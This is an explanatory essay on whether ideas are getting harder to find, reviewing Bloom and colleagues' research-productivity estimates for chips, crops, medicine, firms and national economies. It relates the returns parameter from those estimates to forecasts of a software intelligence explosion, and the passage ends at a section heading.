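# Ideas getting harder to find: what research returns in chips, crops and medicine say about AI software

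## Research effort, research productivity and the returns parameter

Economists who study long-run growth treat new technology as the output of research and measure how much of it a given amount of research yields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured this yield for computer chips, farm crops, medicines, individual companies and the United States economy as a whole, and found that it had dropped steeply in almost every case. Most later work starts from these measurements. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

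Forecasters have built AI takeoff models, which are sets of equations that project how fast AI systems improve once AI does much of the work of AI research. These models depend on the returns to software research, meaning how much better AI software gets for each doubling of the research that goes into it. If the returns are high, better software supplies more research, which improves the software further, and progress accelerates without any new chips (a software intelligence explosion). The same feedback still occurs when returns are low, but it fades over time.

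These two bodies of work are compatible. Even if software ideas get harder to find every year, as ideas did in chips, corn and cancer treatment, the loop can still accelerate, because better software adds researchers at the same time as it uses up the easy ideas. Whether it accelerates depends on which effect is larger, and a fall in research productivity doesn't show which is.

### The idea production function

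In this section, A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the bushels a field yields, and E is research effort. Bloom and colleagues calculate E by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is the yearly growth rate of A, divided by E.

The growth rate in that definition is a percentage, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. A researcher's productivity can therefore fall on this measure even as she adds more transistors each year. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper.

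The idea production function links these quantities:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of A, and the constant θ only sets the scale. The difficulty exponent β determines how much harder further proportional improvement becomes as the technology advances. Each time A doubles, the growth rate produced by the same research effort falls by a factor of 2 to the power β, so it halves if β is 1 and stays the same if β is 0.

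The parallel-work exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power λ, so progress doubles at λ = 1. When λ is below 1, progress less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results. They argue that their wage adjustment already gives less weight to less talented researchers, and that a lower λ would shrink the downward trend in research productivity but not remove it. They also see no consensus on the right value, and rerun the main results with λ at three quarters as a check.

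Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is the special case with β = 0 and λ = 1. The growth rate is then θ times E, so a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth at a constant rate forever, and a subsidy that permanently doubles their number permanently doubles the growth rate.

Charles Jones, later a co-author of the 2017 study, objected that history does not fit this prediction. Research effort in the rich countries had grown enormously, but their growth rates had not risen with it. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model, which later papers use in a form with β above 0. In that form, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower proportional progress. If β = 1, for instance, they raise A by the same absolute amount each year, which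 is a shrinking percentage. Steady exponential growth needs a research workforce that keeps growing, so in Jones's model the long-run growth rate depends on factors such as population growth.

### Returns as a ratio of two growth rates

A steady-growth path is a period in which A and E each grow at a constant rate. Call the rates g_A and g_E. The left-hand side of the equation is g_A, which does not change, so the right-hand side cannot change either. But E to the power λ is growing, at a rate of λ times g_E, and A to the power −β is shrinking, at a rate of β times g_A. For the product to stay constant the two must cancel:

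$$\lambda \, g_E = \beta \, g_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{g_A}{g_E} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = r$$

This ratio, r, is the returns to research. On a steady-growth path, cumulative research effort grows as fast as E, so r is also the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If research effort grows by 4% a year and the technology by 2%, r is 0.5. Calculating r this way requires only the two growth rates, not separate values for λ and β. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. They consider it good enough for rough estimates but warn that it can mislead when λ is small or when growth has not been steady.

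Research productivity equals g_A divided by E. Since g_A is constant on the same path, research productivity falls as fast as E rises. This rate does not depend on β or λ, so a field where research effort grows by 6% a year on a steady-growth path will show research productivity falling by about 6% a year, whether its returns are high or low.

### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research, on a stock of chips that never grows. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, sets the case up by letting A stand for the efficiency of AI software, in the sense of how many hours of human-equivalent research a given amount of computing delivers. Double A, and the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to software efficiency, E = cA, where c is the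 fixed stock of computing. Putting this into the idea production function gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Better software now raises its own growth rate by supplying researchers (the λ) and lowers it by making the next improvement harder (the β). If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, growth fades. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that when r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of researchers, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort.

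The table shows this for three hypothetical technologies with λ = 1. In each, research effort first grows by 6% a year on a steady-growth path, and then AI running on a fixed stock of chips takes over all the research.

| β | r | Growth of A per year, before AI | Research productivity per year, before AI | Time for each doubling of A, compared with the doubling before it, after AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
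| 0.5 | 2 | 12% | falls 6% | 71% as long |
| 1 | 1 | 6% | falls 6% | the same |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3% | falls 6% | twice as long |

The research productivity column alone cannot distinguish these technologies, yet one of them explodes and another fizzles. Falling research productivity shows only that β is above 0, not that r is below 1.

Falling research productivity is not enough to show that β is above 0. If λ is below 1, research productivity falls whenever research effort grows, even if β is 0, because people duplicate each other's work. But if β were 0, more research effort would still raise the growth rate, despite the duplication. In the historical cases, research effort grew and growth did not speed up, so β must be above 0.

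Chips illustrate the distinction. Their research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year, yet Bloom and colleagues calculate a β of only 0.2 for them, the lowest positive value in their study. Research productivity fell so quickly because chip companies were expanding research faster than anyone else, which they had good reason to do given the returns.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare the conditions for a technology to accelerate with and without AI contributing to its own improvement. Without AI in the loop, a technology accelerates on its own only if 1 − β is greater than 1, which means β is negative and ideas get easier to find. They report that software and traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors all fall well short of this. Once AI contributes to its own improvement, the sum gains another term, which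 is λ in the simple case above, so the condition becomes 1 − β + λ > 1. Evidence that a field fails the condition without λ is of little help in forecasting whether it would pass with λ.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average published estimates for three branches of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for a worked example. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than at the start.

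A λ of 1.40 is strange, though, because it means that twice as many researchers working side by side make more than twice the progress. Tadepalli, among others, restricts λ to 1 or less. If λ is capped at 1 and r stays at about 1.39, the explosion still happens but is noticeably slower, with the tenfold speed-up taking about 23 months.

Taken literally, the model implies that A reaches infinity in a finite time whenever r is above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The claim is that growth could follow the curve for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capability, before physical limits push r below 1.

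### One equation, many letters

The equation's notation varies across the literature, and some symbols conflict. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about AI and economic growth, writes φ for the difficulty exponent β. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, does the same but adds a subscript. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use φ for 1 − β, so a high φ means severe diminishing returns in the first two works and mild ones in the third. Bloom and colleagues and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) write S for research effort, while Erdil and colleagues write I.

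The symbol r is the most likely to cause confusion. It can mean the returns to research, but Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the exponent that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) writes as γ. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, so the mix-up is easy to miss, but they differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the returns to research are 2 and Ord's r is 1.5.

### What the threshold takes for granted

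The threshold r = 1 is meaningful only if a doubling of A means that a fixed stock of chips can do twice as much research. A has no natural units, as Tadepalli notes, and the choice of units changes r. For example, if chip progress is measured by the square of transistor density instead of density itself, every growth rate doubles while research effort stays the same, so r doubles even though nothing about the chips has changed.

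Most measurements of AI software track training efficiency, the computing needed to train a model to a given standard, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing needed to run a model. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown how similar the returns are on the two measures. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates for computer vision and for reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error.

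The derivation also assumes that research consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also run experiments, which use chips. Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion then depends on how easily extra research labour can substitute for extra computing. If it substitutes easily, the condition is still λ > β. In an intermediate case, where the two combine in fixed percentage shares, labour's share of λ must exceed β, which is a stricter condition. If labour substitutes poorly, additional AI researchers end up waiting for the same chips, and an explosion requires β to be negative. Whitfill and Wu note that a negative β would allow an explosion with a constant number of human researchers and no AI at all. So someone who thinks experiments are a hard constraint can accept an r of 2 or 3 and still expect no explosion.

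There is also disagreement about what growth in A means. In the derivation, it gives more AI researchers, each no cleverer than before, and Ord prefers to call the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture of the two.

Tadepalli thinks this way of counting researchers is too generous, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, some research tasks always remain beyond AI, though their share keeps shrinking. Unless that share shrinks fast enough, making AI copies cheaper to run eventually stops helping. An r above 1 for efficiency is then still necessary for an explosion but no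 longer sufficient.

The two positions differ mainly in their starting point. Ord describes models in which AI can already do research and development as well as people can. For someone who accepts that premise, r alone is the test, but anyone who doubts it also needs an estimate of how quickly AI will take over the tasks it cannot yet do.

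## Case studies of chips, crops and medicine

Jones's objection to Romer's model rested on totals for whole countries, and in the late 1990s several economists found a possible answer to it. A bigger economy makes more kinds of product, and if their number grows as fast as the number of researchers, the number working on each stays the same. Research on any one product could then be as productive as ever, even though research productivity appears to fall in the national totals.

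To test this, Bloom and colleagues followed single technologies for between 31 and 45 years and asked whether a constant number of researchers would have kept each one improving at a constant percentage rate. The answer was almost always no. The case-study figures below come from their September 2017 working paper. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 kept the same headline figure for chips.

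### Turning research budgets into researchers

For chips, crops and drugs, Bloom and colleagues divide each year's research spending by a skilled wage, the average income that year of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A company that spends $10 million on research in a year when that income is $50,000 counts as having 200 researchers, even if part of the money went on equipment.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adjusts research spending by wages rather than a price index because wages rise faster than prices as an economy gets richer. Suppose a laboratory employs the same 200 people for forty years and improves its product by the same percentage every year. Its payroll still grows faster than prices, so dividing its progress by inflation-adjusted spending would make it look less and less productive. Dividing by the number of people its budget could hire correctly shows constant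 productivity.

The method gives less talented researchers the right weight only if pay reflects ability. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college, so graduate incomes would rise more slowly than pay for a given level of ability. The estimated number of researchers would then grow too fast, which would overstate the fall in research productivity. They repeated the calculations with national income per person instead of the graduate wage and got similar results.

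Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), doubt that pay follows talent closely. They give the example of Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple and who by his own account could design computers with half as many chips as those on sale. Hewlett-Packard paid him $25,000 in 1976, about 1.2 times the average for male graduates. If engineers like him later chose software over chips, chip companies would be paying nearly as much per head for fewer ideas, and part of the apparent growth in effort would really be a loss of talent. One anecdote can't show how large that loss was. But Bloom and colleagues offer no direct evidence that pay tracks talent either, so their correction rests on an assumption.

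Their choice of λ = 1 relies on this correction and on timing. They expect more duplicated work when a field doubles its staff within a year than when it grows over decades. They also cite a theoretical argument that λ could be above 1, because researchers benefit from being part of a larger network. The choice substantially affects the size of the results, since with λ at three quarters, an 18-fold rise in researchers has the effect of about a ninefold rise.

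### Computer chips

Moore's law is the doubling of chip density every two years. Bloom and colleagues express it as growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously (equivalent to 41% compounded annually). They assume the rate stayed constant from 1971 to 2014, rather than measuring it for each decade, because transistor counts over that period lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Any change in their estimate of research productivity for chips therefore comes from their measure of research effort.

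"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on chips by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world, using company accounts and patent records. Effort rose 18-fold from its 1971 level while transistor density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times as many researchers would have made density grow 18 times as fast, and density would now double about every six weeks.

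If Moore's law has slowed at all, research productivity in chips has fallen further than the constant 35% growth rate implies. Measuring progress by transistor counts also makes the fall look smaller. The economics blog Nintil points out that transistor counts have kept growing exponentially while other measures of chip progress, such as computations per dollar, have slowed, so a fall in research productivity measured by transistor counts implies a fall on those measures too.

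Deciding which spending to count is harder. Chip companies do research on things other than packing transistors more tightly, and conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips. Bloom and colleagues tried several rules for what to include.

| Spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 18-fold | −6.8% |
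| Narrow | 8-fold | −4.8% |
| Narrow, with conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | −5.6% |
| Broad, with conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | −7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | −13.6% |
| Intel and AMD only, narrow | 352-fold | −13.6% |

The narrow rule weights each company's research by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. At Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so the rule leaves out around nine-tenths of Intel's recent research. The broad rule counts all research spending by specialist chip companies and applies the patent shares only to conglomerates. The half weight applies to conglomerates and to newer companies that focus on memory chips or on chips for cars and televisions. This weight makes the rise in effort larger, presumably because conglomerates did a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014.

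The two figures near 350 mostly reflect Intel's own growth. In 1971 it was a young company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Its research budget would have grown enormously as it took business from rivals, even if the industry had needed no more researchers. The rules that cover the whole industry give a range of 8-fold to 26-fold.

Earlier drafts gave different numbers. Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016), a post on an economics blog, quotes a 25-fold rise in research effort since 1970 from the first version. In the January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues put the rise at over 75-fold and the fall in research productivity at about 10% a year. By that September, the rise was 18-fold. Research productivity fell in every version, but the size of the fall depends so much on the accounting that the 18 is probably reliable only to within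 a factor of two or so.

Two other kinds of error could affect the count. First, chip designers benefit from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, that aren't counted in the chip budget. These spillovers raise measured research productivity, so they could produce a false decline only if they were larger in the 1970s than later, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that they were. Second, the early records may miss some research. Bloom and colleagues included companies that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. To explain the entire 18-fold rise in research, they would have had to miss about 94% of the research done in 1971.

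Guzey and colleagues try to remove the decline with a different set of adjustments. They begin with the narrow count, which cuts the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold. They then assume that half of all semiconductor research in 2014 was for other uses, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold rise. Next, they assume that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th as talent moved into software. Based on studies that followed mathematically gifted American children into adulthood, they estimate that this would cut ideas per person by a factor of four, which removes the rise. Finally, they assume that chip companies became half as effective as they grew old and bureaucratic. Under these assumptions, chip ideas became twice as easy to find.

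They call this a hypothetical exercise and say it is implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. Only the first step uses a measurement, which Bloom and colleagues made themselves. The effects in the second and third steps may well be real, but their size is a guess. The last step does not correct the count, because if old companies get fewer improvements out of the same researchers, research productivity has fallen, though not because ideas are scarce. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that as many equally able researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. Nobody in the exchange does, so the dispute is about how much research productivity fell. The lowest estimate based on a measurement is a fall of 4.8% a year. The series stops in 2014, so it cannot show whether the decline has continued at that pace.

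### Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat

Bloom and colleagues measure crop technology by yields on American farms, in bushels or pounds harvested per acre planted. Because bad weather and pests can ruin a single harvest, they smooth the series and then take the growth rate over the following five years. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year on average.

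Effort is public and private research spending on each crop in the United States, divided by the graduate wage. Bloom and colleagues measure it in two ways. The narrow measure covers only research on the seed through cross-breeding and genetic modification, including changes that help the plant resist insects or tolerate herbicides. The broad measure adds research on protecting the crop, such as developing pesticides and herbicides. Neither includes research on farm machinery, farm management or what happens after harvest.

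| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in effort, narrow | Research productivity per year, narrow | Rise in effort, broad | Research productivity per year, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0-fold | −9.9% | 5.3-fold | −6.2% |
| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | −7.3% | 7.3-fold | −4.4% |
| Cotton | 10.6-fold | −3.4% | 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 2.0-fold | −3.3% |

Unlike the chip study, the crop study measures changes in the growth rate. Corn's research productivity fell 52-fold on the narrow count, more than twice the factor by which research effort rose, because yield growth more than halved. Yield growth also nearly halved for wheat, but it rose by about a quarter for soybeans and almost tripled for cotton.

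That acceleration explains the one positive entry in the table. On the broad count, research effort on cotton rose 1.7-fold while yield growth rose by more, so research productivity increased by about two thirds over the forty years. Cotton is the only case study in the paper where research productivity ended higher than it began. On the narrow count, effort rose more than tenfold and research productivity fell.

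The broad count seems fairer, because a farmer's harvest depends on controlling weeds and insects as well as on the seed. It rises more slowly because research on crop protection grew less than research on seeds. Averaged across the four crops, research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year on the narrow count and a little over 3% on the broad one. Both counts leave out research done abroad, and yields also depend on factors other than research, such as how much farmers spend on other inputs.

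Guzey and colleagues raise a different objection, that yields have grown linearly. Equal yearly gains are a shrinking percentage of a growing yield, so research productivity falls by definition even with a fixed number of researchers. In their invented wheat example, the yield starts at 100 bushels and grows by 3% a year at first and 2% a year forty years later, with the same number of researchers throughout. Research productivity falls by a third when measured in percentages but rises by 80% when measured in bushels, because 2% of the later yield is 5.4 bushels a year, up from 3.

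Bloom and colleagues answer that straight-line growth strengthens their conclusion, since they asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. The objection also has less force against the real figures, where research effort rose, than against the invented ones, where it stays flat. If corn yields had risen by the same number of bushels every year, research productivity in bushels would have fallen by as much as effort rose, which is 23-fold on the narrow count of effort and fivefold on the broad one.

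### New drugs

Medicine needs a different measure of progress because life expectancy does not grow by a constant percentage. American life expectancy at birth has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. The highest female life expectancy of any country has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Bloom and colleagues therefore measure medical progress in absolute amounts, such as drugs approved or years of life saved. Their results show whether research productivity fell, but cannot be converted into a β comparable with the one for chips.

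Guzey and colleagues object to this switch. They argue that by choosing whichever unit makes past progress look steady, Bloom and colleagues ensure that research productivity falls whenever effort grows. A different unit can reverse the result. If each extra year of life expectancy takes more ideas than the one before, so that life expectancy rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. Ideas are easier to find by this measure, but each one adds less to life expectancy, so the amount of research needed to lengthen lives is the same under either unit.

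The simplest medical measure is the number of new molecular entities (new chemical or biological drugs) that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Bloom and colleagues compare it with the research spending that member companies report to the American drug industry's trade association, again divided by the graduate wage. The spending figures include these companies' overseas research but not the research that foreign companies do in their own countries.

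Research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 but more than doubled over the next seven years, so the decline over the whole period was fivefold, or 3.5% a year. The measured decline would have been about 6.5% a year if the data had ended in 2007. Drug approvals in 2014 and 2015 were among the highest on record, but two good years could be chance, and the series ends too soon to show whether the recovery lasted.

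The count also gives a minor variation on an existing treatment the same weight as a breakthrough. Only two or three of each year's approvals become commercial successes, but every approved drug counts equally. The total also combines approvals for unrelated diseases.

### Cancer and heart disease

To get closer to what medicine is for, Bloom and colleagues estimate the years of life saved as fewer people die of a particular disease. They begin with a person who faces two constant risks of death per year, δ₁ from the disease and δ₂ from everything else. Life expectancy is then 1/(δ₁ + δ₂), and a small fall in δ₁ raises it by

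$$\Delta LE = \frac{\delta_1}{\delta_1+\delta_2} \times LE \times \left(-\frac{\Delta\delta_1}{\delta_1}\right)$$

The first term is the share of deaths from the disease, the second is the years of life a person loses by dying of it, and the third is the percentage fall in its death rate. For example, if cancer causes a fifth of deaths, its victims lose 20 years each and its death rate drops by 2% in a year, the gain is 0.08 years of life per person, or 80 years per thousand people. A similar formula holds when the risks vary with age.

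"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" derives the cancer death rate from the share of patients aged 50 and over who survive five years after diagnosis. For heart disease it uses deaths among everyone aged 55 to 64, because much of the improvement came from fewer people developing the disease.

Nobody publishes a long series of research spending by disease, so here the study drops the wage method. It measures effort by the number of papers about the disease in PubMed, the main database of medical research, or by the number of those papers that report clinical trials. Many other studies treat papers as the output of research, not as a measure of effort. If scientists now publish more papers per person than they used to, the paper count overstates the growth in effort.

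| Disease | Rise in effort, all papers | Research productivity per year, all papers | Rise in effort, trials only | Research productivity per year, trials only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | −0.6% | 14.1-fold | −5.1% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | −6.8% | 16.3-fold | −10.1% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | −3.7% | 24.2-fold | −7.2% |

The paper's summary gives different figures for two of these rates: 5.7% instead of 5.1% for all cancers, and 6.1% instead of 6.8% for breast cancer. Only the table's rates match the reported total declines.

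Research productivity fell on all six measures, though the decline for all cancers combined nearly disappears when research is measured by all papers instead of only trials. Progress against cancer also sped up, with the years of life saved annually nearly tripling over the period. The declines are steeper when only trials are counted because the number of published trials grew much faster than the number of papers. Trials are closer to treatments that could save lives, but counting only trials leaves out the laboratory work that leads to them.

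Research productivity for both cancer measures rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. The years of life saved annually across all cancers peaked at more than 100 per thousand people around 1990 and fell to about 60 in the 2000s. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per published trial fell from more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people to just over one for all cancers, and from around 16 years to less than one for breast cancer. The decline for all cancers was therefore around sevenfold in the 21 years from 1985, compared with less than fivefold over the full 31 years from 1975.

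Earlier diagnosis may account for some of the initial rise. Screening finds cancers sooner, which raises five-year survival even if patients die no later than they otherwise would have, so its spread can look like progress in treatment. Bloom and colleagues treat the rise as real and suggest that in some fields ideas get easier to find at first and harder later. With a fixed, positive β, the idea production function cannot reproduce that pattern, because it implies that research productivity falls from the start.

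## Company and national data, and the objections to the finding

A few technologies can't show what happened to research in general. Ideas could get harder to find in chips and corn while inventors keep opening new fields, as they did when electric power followed steam. Bloom and colleagues therefore also measured research productivity for the whole United States economy and for more than a thousand listed companies. These data are much broader than the case studies, but what they measure is less clear, and several objections to the finding apply mainly to them.

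### The United States economy since the 1930s

For the economy as a whole, the technology level A is total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. Bloom and colleagues average its growth rate over each decade. To measure research effort, they start with the national accounts' figure for investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. They divide this figure by the earnings of male graduates, as in the case studies.

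Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, and research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower growth of total factor productivity accounts for the rest, a factor of less than two. At this rate research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

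Research productivity declined unevenly. It fell eightfold from the 1960s to the 2000s, close to the long-run pace, but only 1.7-fold, or about 2.7% a year, from the 1980s to the 2000s. It rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when growth recovered by more than research expanded.

Total factor productivity also rises when workers and capital move from badly run companies to better ones, which has little to do with research. The effort figure leaves out research done abroad. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that no reasonable correction would change the basic result. Allowing for duplicated work by setting λ to three quarters instead of 1 makes a modest difference, giving a fall of 4.1% a year.

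### Listed companies

Some growth models treat each company as a separate line of products. Under those models, the case studies could still be misleading, because research effort per company would have stayed flat if the number of companies making chips had grown as fast as the industry's research. To test this, Bloom and colleagues used Compustat, a database of the accounts of companies listed on American stock markets.

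Company accounts don't record ideas, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses growth as a sign of them. It measures growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker, each averaged over a decade. The paper argues for sales and employment because a company with a better product sells more and hires more. Sales per worker is a less reliable sign, because in many standard models competition evens it out across companies, however inventive each one is.

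"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" starts with 15,128 companies that reported research spending after 1980. A company enters the sample if, in each of two consecutive decades, it has at least three yearly growth figures and grew on average. The paper excludes 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis, so its 2000s end in 2007 and its 2010s run from 2010 to 2015. When growth is measured by sales, these rules leave 1,712 companies over two decades, 469 over three and 149 over four.

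At the 469 companies, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8, or 6.7% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2, or 11.1% a year. The gap implies that sales growth more than halved, so productivity fell partly because research budgets rose and partly because growth slowed.

Research productivity rose at 11.9% of these companies and stayed roughly constant, changing by less than 1% a year in either direction, at 4.3%. The share with rising research productivity was higher among companies followed for two decades (22.1%) and for four (14.8%). Companies vary widely, but the assumption of constant research productivity fits very few of them.

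Bloom and colleagues leave out decades in which a company's sales shrank, reasoning that innovation doesn't make sales fall, so a decline is a poor measure of the company's ideas. This could bias the sample. As a check, they keep such companies and set any growth rate below 1% to 1%, which enlarges the sample to 986 and gives a fall of 10.3% a year. Their other variations on the three-decade sales result give falls between 8.9% and 14.4%. One of these is supposed to weight every company equally instead of by number of researchers, but its figures match the main result to the last digit. That looks like a copying error, so it is hard to tell how much a few large research budgets affect the average.

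None of these checks accounts for a company's age. Many companies go public while they are growing fast, then slow down as their markets fill up. A company that triples its research over the same years will show falling research productivity even if its engineers are as inventive as ever. Competition matters too, because if every company in an industry improves its products at the same pace, none gains customers from the others. The company data show that the pattern is widespread, but they can't be used to estimate r for any particular technology.

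### Germany and China

The United States led the world in technology for most of this period and grew unusually fast after the Second World War, so its decline in research productivity might have been a return to normal. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the same method to Germany and China. Their German data come from a yearly innovation survey and cover 64,902 companies between 1992 and 2017, half of which had 31 employees or fewer. The Chinese data cover 3,947 much larger, listed companies between 2001 and 2019.

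Companies drop in and out of the voluntary German survey, and the method needs long records, so most of the data can't be used. The remaining samples contain 230 to 1,317 German companies, depending on the measure, and 332 to 601 Chinese ones. Boeing and Hünermund compare two successive decades, so the two-decade American sample is the closest match.

| Measure of growth | United States, two decades | United States, three decades | Germany, two decades | China, two decades |
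|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −13.6% | −11.1% | −7.8% | −27.3% |
| Employment | −10.3% | −14.5% | −7.0% | −15.4% |
| Sales per worker | −7.9% | −4.5% | −2.4% | −23.1% |
| Stock-market value | −12.2% | −9.2% | – | −29.3% |
| Sales of new products | – | – | −3.7% | – |

*Change in research productivity per year.*

The German figures show research productivity falling by an average of 5.2% a year. Boeing and Hünermund call this very close to the American result, but the American figure they use, a halving every 13 years, is for the whole economy. The German declines are between about a third and two thirds as steep as those at American companies over two decades. Research effort also grew more slowly at the German companies, by 1.5% to 4.9% a year. Boeing and Hünermund infer that larger companies with big research budgets drove most of the German decline, because research productivity looks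 closer to constant when all companies are weighted equally.

In China, research productivity fell by an average of 23.8% a year, a rate that would halve it every three years. Research effort at the same companies grew by 21% to 24% a year. Boeing and Hünermund warn against projecting this decline forward, since it slowed to 7.3% a year between the first and second halves of the 2010s. They attribute the steep decline to China's shift from growth driven mainly by investment to growth driven more by innovation. If investment produced most of the early growth, dividing that growth by a small research budget makes early research look far more productive than it was. The Chinese figure is therefore weak evidence of how hard ideas were to find.

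### Research spread over more products

The case studies started from the objection that national totals are misleading if researchers spread across more products. For example, if 10,000 researchers working on 100 products become 40,000 working on 400, each product may improve as fast as before, but research productivity calculated from the totals falls to a quarter of its earlier level. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* makes the same point about industries and concludes that researchers have to look at individual sectors and companies.

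The case studies answer this objection because they count the research effort on a single product, and that effort rose. Bloom and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones. In that case the national total is the right measure, and it shows the 41-fold fall.

Neither answer rules out the possibility that research productivity is falling for every existing product but constant in the invention of new ones, with all the extra researchers going to existing products. Bloom and colleagues accept that this is conceivable but know of no growth model that would produce it. It would require a growing economy that never puts additional researchers into inventing new products, the one activity where their productivity had not fallen.

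The objection doesn't change r for a single technology with its own count of researchers, unless that count includes people working on something else. The narrow version of the chip count leaves out most of Intel's recent research for this reason. The objection matters more for the whole economy. If the number of products grew as fast as the number of researchers, national totals would overstate how much research each improvement needs, and an r calculated from them would be too low.

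### Less able researchers

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that a substantial part of the historical decline in research productivity occurred because the growing research sector drew in people with less talent for research. In their model, people choose between research and other work. They use the distribution of earnings in the two sectors to estimate how researchers' average ability has changed, and conclude that it has fallen substantially.

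Ekerdt and Wu regard this part of the decline as temporary, because it lasts only while research takes up a growing share of the workforce, which can't continue forever. The diminishing returns in Jones's model are permanent, since they come from the advance of the technology itself. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, a β calculated from the past century is too high, because the calculation counts the temporary effect as permanent.

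Bloom and colleagues rely on their wage adjustment here, but it can miss part of the problem even where pay follows ability. To attract more researchers, employers may have to raise research pay relative to other graduate jobs, which also raises pay for their best researchers, who would have done the work anyway. Research budgets then grow faster than the amount of research they buy, and dividing by the average graduate wage doesn't correct for that.

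This objection could change r even for one well-defined technology, because r depends on how fast effort grew. Suppose a technology improved by 3% a year while measured effort grew by 6%, so r is 0.5. If a third of that growth in effort only made up for falling ability, true effort grew by 4% and r is 0.75. The corrected r is also more useful for AI doing research, because running more copies of a model doesn't make the copies less able.

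### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

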